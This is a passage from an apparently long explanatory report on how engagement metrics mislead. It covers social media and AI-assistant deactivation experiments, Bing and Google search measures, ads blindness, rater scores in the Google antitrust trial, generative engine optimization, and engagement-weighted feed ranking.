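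The researchers gave other participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People would have no reason to pay for limits if their choices in the moment always matched their considered preferences. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had described as ideal, so just making the tool available would probably have had a smaller effect.

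Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that participants would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is about twice the reduction that the time limits produced, so the estimate depends a good deal on the model. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

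Participants also repeatedly underestimated how much they would use their phones. The user in Kleinberg's model has perfect foresight and could not make this mistake. The mistake matters because someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95 opens the app expecting a session worth 9 and gets one worth −9. A few such evenings might teach them to expect less, but if people can make this mistake, we can't safely assume that every visit is worthwhile.

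But people can use a product more than they want to and still gain a lot from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. That is less than half the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to its users. Most participants thought their smartphones made their lives better, and 19 per cent thought the opposite. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much time they spent on them.

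### Paying people to stay away

Taking a product away from some of its users and asking how they feel is a more direct test of whether people judge it correctly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, run with researchers at Meta before the 2020 American election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only.

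At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The people who had left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of these answers. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) If the scores are normally distributed, this would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. It looks statistically significant by itself, but it misses the researchers' preset threshold after adjusting for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

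Other experiments with social media also find small gains. When people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, an index of their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among the people Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid to cut down, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Neither the payments nor the time limits significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, and the time limits did not significantly affect overall wellbeing either.

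These gains are small, but they pose a problem for the revealed-preference argument. If people used Facebook and Instagram because it made them feel better, those who stopped should have felt worse. Yet most users want money before they will stop. People may misjudge how the platforms affect their mood. Or they may put up with feeling slightly worse because they want news, entertainment or contact with friends. In that case, the high valuations and the small gains in mood could both be accurate, and whether quitting makes people better off would depend on whether welfare is measured by valuations or by mood.

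The effect of leaving an app also depends on what people do instead. In the Meta study, phone records showed that people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, and is weak evidence of how people would feel if they spent that time with friends or asleep. The averages may also hide larger effects in some groups. The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram from women under 25, although neither comparison was planned in advance.

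The newest experiment applies the method to AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Participants were randomly assigned to have more than 30 AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also reported meeting more people in person and having more social support, and spent no less time working. Some people in the group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. But the experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or wider psychological wellbeing.

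For ChatGPT, at least, the daily time with AI that a company might count as engagement did not indicate who would gain more from giving it up. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

These experiments all rely on what people say about themselves. Participants knew that they were in a study about quitting and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Having the control group quit briefly as well makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey, two weeks after the experiment, the people who had gone without AI for longer reported spending much less time with it than the control group did, but usage records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference. Reported loneliness was also still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group, but usage records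 can't verify how lonely people felt.

Both experiments also left out the people who value the products most. Allcott and colleagues included only users who would leave for $25 a week, and Zhao and colleagues included only those who would accept $40. The average user might therefore gain less from quitting than the participants did, or might even end up worse off.

### Wishing that nobody had it

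Someone with perfect self-control, who judges a product's effects exactly, can still use it every day and wish that it didn't exist. Suppose a student's life in a world without a certain app has a value of 0. Once all her friends use the app and she doesn't, she misses their plans and their jokes, and the value drops to −10. If she joins, it rises to −4. Joining makes her 6 better off, so she joins, but she would be another 4 better off if nobody had the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show how the usual measure of consumer surplus goes wrong here:

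gain from using the app = value of the app's existence − value of being left out

In the example, this is −4 − (−10) = 6. Consumer surplus counts only the 6 because it compares using the app with being the one person who doesn't, so the app appears more valuable when being left out is more unpleasant.

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure both quantities among American college students. They asked each student to choose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks for some amount of money, until the choices narrowed down what the account was worth to that student. A computer would set the actual offer, and students would get it only if they had already accepted a lower sum, so they couldn't raise the payment by exaggerating.

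Students first put a price on deactivating their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They then priced it again, assuming the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they considered having every participating student's account deactivated, including their own, and could either ask for money to accept this or give up money to make it happen. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the averages below, which come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

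| What the students were valuing | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account, while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Their own account, after a request to others to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Having the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave alone but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Taken at face value, this means that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where no one has it. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. Among students who didn't use TikTok, the share was 83 per cent, which suggests that the app also harms people who never appear in its metrics. Asked why they still used a platform they wanted gone, users most often cited the fear of missing out.

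As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about navigation apps, which people have little reason to use just because their friends do. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. The negative figures for TikTok and Instagram are therefore unlikely to result from the method or from a general dislike of technology companies.

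There are better reasons to doubt the exact sums. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The campus-wide deactivation would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45 per cent.

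The two questions also give different answers about which platform is the worse trap. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would pay for a campus without it, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. This may be because imagining four weeks without a platform on one campus is different from imagining a whole world without it. The average for Instagram is also close enough to zero that a different sample of students might have made it positive. The large gap between the value of one's own account and the value of having the platform around is much harder to explain away.

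If people use a product partly because it hurts to be without it, a company can increase use by making it hurt more. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones display messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. A social app could do something similar by telling people who are away what their friends are posting. More of them would return, and the company's figures would improve, even if they all would have preferred the app without that feature.

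### What small effects can and cannot rule out

The deactivation experiments strongly influence the debate about teenagers and social media. The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012, and some researchers largely blame social media. Critics reply that if social media were the main cause, people who quit would feel much better than they do. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these critics are comparing two different things.

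Most participants in these trials give up social media after years of use, but the worry is about teenagers who start. A girl who has learned to compare herself constantly with other people online may keep doing so after she deletes the app. The trials also usually last a few weeks, while the exposure lasts for years. Felton notes that the benefits of quitting might grow with time or wear off as people get used to it. Most importantly, one person quits while nearly all her friends carry on. She may still hear about what they post, be affected by their low moods, and miss events that they arrange online.

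What people do without a product also depends on whether others have lost it. When the United States was considering a ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps more if everybody lost TikTok than if they alone did. People would therefore replace an app differently after a ban than after quitting on their own, so an experiment on individuals can't predict the effect of a ban.

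The existing trials measure what matters to a person deciding whether to delete an app, and they suggest that the average user can expect to feel a little better at most. But they are a poor test of whether people would be better off if the app had never spread. Felton's argument shows only that individual quitting could have small effects whether or not the app's spread made people worse off. It doesn't show that the harm is large.

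Evidence about whole communities is scarce. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health when it spread in 2004 and 2005. Their study comes closer to measuring the effect of everyone joining, but Facebook didn't yet have a news feed in those years. Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups instead of individuals, so that a participant's friends give up the product too.

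## What happened when search engines were judged by their usage numbers?

People usually open a search engine to find something and leave, so it is easier to tell when extra use is a bad sign than it is with social media. A bug in an A/B test once gave some users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent.

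Both numbers rose because the search engine was failing. People who didn't find what they wanted reworded their query and tried again. Bing didn't count a query again if someone retyped the same words within half an hour, but it counted a reworded query as a new one. Revenue rose because the ordinary results were so bad that the ads looked more relevant, and people clicked on more of them.

This was awkward for Microsoft because two of the top goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. A team that judged the test by those goals would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers leave. The test measured only short-term effects, so it doesn't show that Bing's users would have left.

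### Splitting up the query count

To find a better measure, the Bing team broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. In the invented example below, a search engine with 1,000 users gets worse.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
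|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20,000 |
| First month after | 1,000 | 9 | 2.5 | 22,500 |
| Sixth month after | 1,000 | 7 | 2.5 | 17,500 |

In the first month, total queries rise by 12.5 per cent, although people come back 10 per cent less often. By the sixth month the total is below its original level, but an A/B test lasting a few weeks would have ended long before then.

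The number of users should grow if the product is good, but an A/B test can't show this, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. Queries per session should usually fall, since people want to finish their task quickly. But this number also falls when people give up, so the Bing team wanted to reduce it only as long as users still completed their tasks. That left sessions per user, which the team wanted to increase because satisfied users should come back more often. The team made it a key part of the criterion for judging experiments. Revenue per user could not be the only criterion, and the team wanted to raise it only if measures such as sessions per user didn't suffer.

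Sessions per user is still a proxy, because someone who fails to find a train time in the morning and tries again after lunch adds a session. The team would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

### Making the results worse on purpose

Microsoft researchers had already run an experiment that could test whether bad results drive people away, described in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013). For 47 days in early 2011, they gave half of 2.2 million American users of a large search engine an older, less sophisticated ranking model. The older model scored about 3 points lower on a standard measure of relevance. For example, it did not put the page people wanted at the top when they searched for "yahoo email".

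On the first day, users with the worse results typed 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and the difference was already statistically significant. Sessions per user should have fallen, but they rose for three days before declining. The early rise could have been chance, and the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team that looked at either number after three days might have concluded that the old ranking model was an improvement.

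Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the control group, a difference of about 0.3 per cent. They were also no quicker to stop using the search engine altogether. One reason the difference was so small is that the top three results, which are mostly what people look at, stayed the same for many queries.

Song and colleagues therefore looked for people who had seen bad results. Human assessors helped them identify about 450 queries for which the older model's top three results were much worse. The researchers selected users who first typed one of these queries after the third week, about 5,000 in each group. Until then, the two groups had behaved alike. Within a few days, the people who got bad results had 5 per cent fewer daily sessions than the control group, and at the worst point they had 20 per cent fewer.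 The number of different queries they typed rose for about a week as they struggled to find things, then fell too.

The users who kept coming back also changed what they searched for. Before they saw the bad results, about 40 per cent of their queries were navigational, such as "facebook" to reach Facebook. By day 40 the share was as high as 64 per cent. They seem to have stopped trusting the search engine with harder questions. The proportion of their queries that led to a click fell at first but then recovered, because easy queries usually produce something worth clicking on. This made the search engine appear to improve while its results were as bad as before.

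The selected users are not typical, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't say how much an ordinary drop in quality would reduce searching. The experiment does support Bing's choice of sessions per user over total queries, provided the team waits long enough. The share of queries that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on the page could give an earlier warning, because it fell as soon as the ranking got worse. The researchers also tried to predict whether frequent users would search more or less in the following week. Predictions based only on past session counts were hardly better than a coin toss, but a model that also used clicks, session length and similar signals was right 72 per cent of the time.

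### The same argument at Google

Google had a dispute about query counts in early 2019, when it feared it would miss its revenue goals for search. It declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency that lasted seven weeks. Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. Search Engine Land quotes him as writing that Google could easily increase queries in the short term in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. Gomes later testified that he was "discussing things we would never do".

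The email shows that Google's head of search knew the query count could reward a worse product, but it is not evidence that Google made it worse. After the emergency, the company created a metric based on groups of queries, which is closer to the task count Bing had wanted. Gomes testified that a metric "of just using queries is not one that optimizes appropriately".

A company can also drop a target for reasons unrelated to its users. In emails from February 2019, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published as evidence, a Google employee asked to have the query growth figures removed from the company's list of objectives because she feared they would leak and create expectations among investors.

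### How people learn to ignore ads

Ads cause a similar problem. Showing more of them usually brings in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Suppose a search engine shows more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 12 per cent. If users gradually become 15 per cent less likely to click on any ad, revenue ends up at 1.12 × 0.85 = 0.952 of its original level, a loss of almost 5 per cent. A two-week A/B test would show most of the gain but little of the loss.

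Running the test for longer isn't enough, because the immediate effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. These variations can be larger than the slow effect the researchers want to measure. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains two ways to deal with this.

One method is to end the test by showing both groups the same ads. If the people who used to see more ads now click less than the others, the difference must come from what they saw before. But researchers learn nothing until the test is over, which can take months. The other method adds a new group of people each day, who see the new version for only that day and have almost no chance to get used to it. On any day, researchers can compare them with people who have seen the new version since the test began. Both groups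 see the same ads that day, so only their past experience differs.

Hohnhold and colleagues used these methods to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, rising or falling depending on how good the ads had been. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the important factors were how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were. These can be measured quickly, so Google built a model that predicts the slow effect from short-term data.

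Google then changed how it chose ads and, over two years, cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business. Music listeners also respond slowly to ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the Pandora radio service to nine different levels of advertising. Keeping listeners at those levels for 21 months to capture long-run effects tripled the estimate of how sensitive they were to ads.

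Google's result is encouraging because a better long-term measure led the company to do something that users presumably liked. But the experiments measured whether people click on ads, which Google had a financial reason to care about. The same method would have given Google no reason to remove an annoying feature that never reduced clicks or revenue.

### Asking people to judge the results

Besides tracking user behaviour, search companies pay people to rate results according to detailed guidelines. Craswell and Radlinski, two researchers at Bing, explain why companies need both. Someone who types "florida songs" knows whether they want songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida, but a paid rater can only guess. On the other hand, a trained rater can spot that a page from a national health institute is better than one from an abandoned health blog, while users may be content with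 the blog because they never saw the better page.

Google's main rating score is called IS, for "information satisfaction". One version covers the top five results and gives the first result five times the weight of the fifth. In internal documents, Google warns staff that the score only approximates how useful the results are, because raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and don't always notice when a query calls for recent news. For example, people who search for "nice pictures" normally want attractive images, but on the day of a terrorist attack in the French city of Nice, most of them wanted news. Google could detect this from users' behavior within minutes.

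The score became important in the American government's antitrust case against Google. One issue was whether Google's agreements to be the default search engine on phones and browsers had deprived its rivals of the user data they needed to compete. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, tried to measure how much the data mattered. Six parts of Google's ranking system were retrained on roughly the amount of data that Bing had, and raters scored the results. The score fell by 0.113 points, give or take 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing was 3.924 points, so Fox concluded that Google's extra user data explained 2.9 per cent of its lead.

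The computer scientist Douglas Oard, an expert for the government, accused Google of "teaching to the test". In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), he pointed out that Google had used raters' scores to train or adjust all six parts, while Bing had not trained on them. Google would therefore do better on this score than its results deserved, much like the pupils in Campbell's Texarkana example. Another trial exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice supports the claim that Google used raters' scores, because it lists raters' labels among the data from which Google builds most of its ranking signals.

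Oard argued that the comparison was unfair to Bing in two other ways. The raters judged only the mobile version of the results, although Google considered the two search engines comparable on desktop computers. And Google sometimes collected Bing's results for rating without giving Bing the user's location, so a search for a local business would return poor results.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Google's lawyer cross-examined Oard the same day, concentrating on how Google had collected the results. Fox had reported that Google had since solved its problems with collecting Bing's pages, but Oard thought there were several such problems and that Fox had dealt with a different one from the missing location data. Oard admitted that he hadn't calculated how much the missing data affected the gap. He also agreed that rating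 experiments are valuable and said he had no prior view on whether a test with real users would show a larger or smaller gap.

Even if Oard was right about teaching to the test, correcting for it might not change Fox's result much. If the true gap were 2 points instead of 3.924, user data would still explain only 5.7 per cent of the gap. Oard's other objections weakened Fox's conclusion more. The experiment retrained six parts of the system but left out others that use the data, including spelling correction and the placing of images and videos. It also could not measure how much user data had helped Google's engineers invent and test improvements over the years. The judge, Amit Mehta, gave Fox's experiment little weight, partly because Google had used it only for the lawsuit.

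When Mehta asked what a test with real users would look like, Oard suggested retraining all of Google's search engine on only as much data as Bing had and showing the results to one in 20 users. If they spent less time on the pages they opened, or left Google for another search engine, the loss of data would have had a substantial effect. This would test the search engine as a whole, and Google could not do well just by training on raters' scores. But, as in Bing's case, users' behaviour can take a long time to reflect a drop in quality.

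In 2020, Google deliberately lowered the quality of its search results for about three months. The drop was one IS point, about twice the loss Google would expect from removing all of Wikipedia. Its worldwide search revenue fell by less than 1 per cent, and Mehta concluded that Google could make its product significantly worse without losing much money. Ryan Moulton, the engineer who set up the experiments, disagreed in comments that Search Engine Roundtable collected. He said the experiments tested how well Google could measure a change in quality, not how much the change mattered. He also warned that short-term and long-term measures of use can move in opposite directions.

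Both readings can be true. Three months may be too short for people to change their habits, and a search engine that comes with the phone may keep its users even when it gets worse. In either case, a small loss of revenue is poor evidence that users lost little.

### How publishers adapt

Publishers adapt their pages to a search engine's ranking, as they do to a feed's. If pages with more headings rank higher, for example, publishers add headings. They now also adapt pages to AI-written answers, which summarise several web pages and cite some of them. Marketers call this generative engine optimization.

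Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many publishers do this repeatedly. They took 20 queries in each of six areas, such as retail, news and debate, with between five and ten documents for each query. The simulation then ran for 20 rounds, each with these steps:

1. An AI model ranks the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10 per cent with the rest, using 25 features such as length, readability and the number of citations. It picks the five features that best predict success.
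3. Another AI model rewrites about 29 per cent of the less successful documents to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

A third AI model regularly scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers then calculated how strongly a document's quality correlated with its similarity to the winners. A correlation of 1 would mean the documents most like the winners were always the best, and 0 would mean similarity to the winners didn't help predict quality.

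The correlation was already weak, and it fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The largest fall was for general web questions, from 0.202 to 0.095. To check whether rewriting alone was responsible, the researchers repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen targets. The correlation then hardly changed in retail and debate, and in news it fell by 0.036 instead of 0.104. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from trying to rank higher.

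The documents did not generally get worse. Their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail. This is closer to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law than to overoptimisation, since the ranking became a poorer guide to quality without necessarily lowering it. Readers can still be worse served if the ranking leads them to the wrong documents. By the end, AI-written answers based on the documents covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points for general web questions, but about 3 points more in debate.

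The simulation is simpler than the real web. Its ranking model never changes, whereas a search company can respond when publishers exploit a weakness. Its publishers also learn exactly which features are succeeding, while real publishers have to guess. The quality scores came from an AI model, although they agreed moderately well with human judgements (a correlation of 0.58).

### When the search engine writes the answer

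In the simulation, Gao, Su and colleagues also asked the ranking model to write answers and cite its sources. A cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85 per cent of the time. A publisher who learns to rank well can therefore influence what an AI-written answer is based on, even if the reader never opens the page.

AI-written answers make the older measures of success harder to interpret. The experiment with degraded results counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed for 30 seconds. That measure would count a query as a failure if the user read a complete and correct answer at the top of the page and clicked on nothing. The number of queries is still hard to interpret too, because a follow-up question may mean that the answer was interesting or that it missed the point.

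Microsoft has said publicly that large AI models substantially improved the quality of Bing's results. When Google's lawyer raised this at the trial, Oard said that he had not analysed the claim but had no reason to doubt it. Checking it would require knowing what Microsoft means by quality. Better relevance scores would show that Bing interprets queries better, but not that the answers it writes are true.

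Suppose 100 people ask a search engine whether they can take two medicines together. It gives 85 of them the right answer and 15 a wrong answer that sounds just as convincing. All 100 stop after one query, and most are satisfied and come back the next day. Sessions per user, Bing's remedy for the misleading query count, would not reveal the 15 errors, because it depends on people noticing they were badly served. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. To find the errors, somebody has to compare the answers with reliable medical information, or check what people believe and do after reading them.

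## What happened when feeds were ranked by engagement?

Unlike people using a search engine, people who open a social media feed usually aren't asking for anything in particular, so the company has to guess what they want to see, mostly from how they responded to earlier posts.

### How weights decide the order

Most large platforms, including X, rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as clicking on a post, watching to the end, replying or sharing. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even if every prediction stays the same. In this invented example, a feed ranks a video of a dog on a skateboard and an angry video about a plan to close a street to cars.

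| Action | Dog video | Street video | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 30% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Watch to the end | 50% | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Reply | 1% | 8% | 3 | 15 |
| Share | 2% | 3% | 3 | 5 |
| **Score with old weights** | 1.39 | 0.73 | | |
| **Score with new weights** | 1.05 | 1.65 | | |

The dog comes first under the old weights and the street comes first under the new ones, because replies now add 1.2 points to the street's score. Both orders use the same predictions, so testing the accuracy of those predictions can't show which order is better for the user, and someone has to decide how much a reply counts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform where the weights follow from the company's business goals.

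The ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in spring 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like that was equally likely. The formula gave the same weight to replies that thanked the author and replies that insulted them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Feeds would show more from friends and family and less from businesses and the media. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company was publicly admitting that time spent was a poor proxy for value to users.

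Facebook used a points system to measure what was "meaningful". The Wall Street Journal described it in 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. According to the Journal, the company also had a less public motive: users had been commenting and posting less, and staff worried that those users might eventually leave.

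Under these rules, an hour spent arguing beneath a news story could earn as many points as an hour spent catching up with old friends. Facebook's own data scientists warned that the system was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Facebook's researchers later found that posts that attracted angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active on Facebook. In this case, at least, the company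 could have improved quality years earlier without losing engagement.

Other fixes risked lowering the metric. Facebook had stopped boosting political and health posts that its models predicted people would reshare widely, and staff thought extending this to other subjects would make the feed healthier. According to an internal memo quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, which Facebook had introduced as a metric to make the feed healthier.

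Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that it had a team working to stop them. A spokesperson added that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that the formula favoured some kinds of bad content. The published documents don't show how much worse the feed became overall, or how many users would have preferred the old one.

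### YouTube's three targets

YouTube also changed its target in 2012, when it added watch time to its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at the company. Watch time was harder than views to inflate with a misleading title, but people can still regret a video they watched for an hour.

YouTube started asking some viewers to give videos they had watched one to five stars. It counts the time spent watching as valuable only if the rating is four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts the ratings everyone else would give. These predictions come closer to people's considered judgement than clicks do, though they are still a proxy.

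### Comparing Twitter's feed with a chronological one

Researchers outside a company can measure what its ranking algorithm selects. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for 806 American Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

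People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows a lot of angry commentators is partly responsible for having an angry feed. Comparing the algorithm's feed with a chronological one shows what the algorithm adds to that choice. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the algorithm's selection.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
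|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers might have misjudged what authors were feeling, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results.

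One of the predictions the researchers registered in advance was that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious with the algorithm's tweets. They reasoned that companies keep the algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more angry, sad and anxious.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm, but they liked its political tweets less, so it was probably doing better with other subjects. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, but anyone who took this as a measure of satisfaction would have missed that users wanted fewer of the political tweets it chose.

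The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It probably also understates the algorithm's influence, because people find accounts to follow through the algorithmic feed, which gradually shapes what appears in their chronological feed too.

### What changes when people lose the algorithm?

A tweet that makes someone angry for a minute may not change what they think a month later. To look for lasting effects, researchers working with Meta switched some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram.

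People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

This null result is compatible with the Twitter audit, which measured people's reactions to particular tweets right after they read them. It also has two weaknesses as evidence that ranking is harmless. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. For part of the experiment, then, researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that was stricter than usual. Milli and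 colleagues also note that changing only some people's feeds can't show how ranking affects everyone by changing what others post.

A later experiment on X suggests another reason why switching the algorithm off may have so little effect. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative, for example on the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way did not change their views to a comparable degree. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

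Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had already used the algorithmic feed for years. If the main effects come from starting to use it, an experiment that takes it away will miss them. Felton makes a similar argument about trials in which people quit social media. Even on X, though, neither feed had a significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. In another experiment on X, moving hostile political posts up or down in about 1,200 people's feeds for ten days before the 2024 election did change their feelings towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale (Piccardi et al., 2025).

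These studies are mostly about politics. If a feed makes people more conservative, that isn't evidence that they are worse off, and a feed could waste their evenings without changing their opinions. The Twitter audit is more useful for judging whether users are worse off, because participants said what they wanted to see.

### How creators respond

A feed's ranking also affects what people make for it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes creators moving towards formats and topics known to produce engagement, such as emotional or sensational ones. Something like this seems to have followed Facebook's 2018 ranking change. According to the Wall Street Journal, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. Facebook's researchers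 reported that one political party in Poland had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and that the party's social media team attributed this to the new algorithm. These complaints come from interested parties, but professionals who can see their own engagement figures are likely to respond to them.

Creators can attract engagement by making better work or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how they combine the two when they compete on an engagement metric. An invented example, simpler than the model itself, shows the main idea. Suppose that

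engagement = quality + tricks

reader's gain = 1 + quality − tricks

and that people stop reading anything that would leave them with a gain below 0. Quality takes effort and tricks are free.

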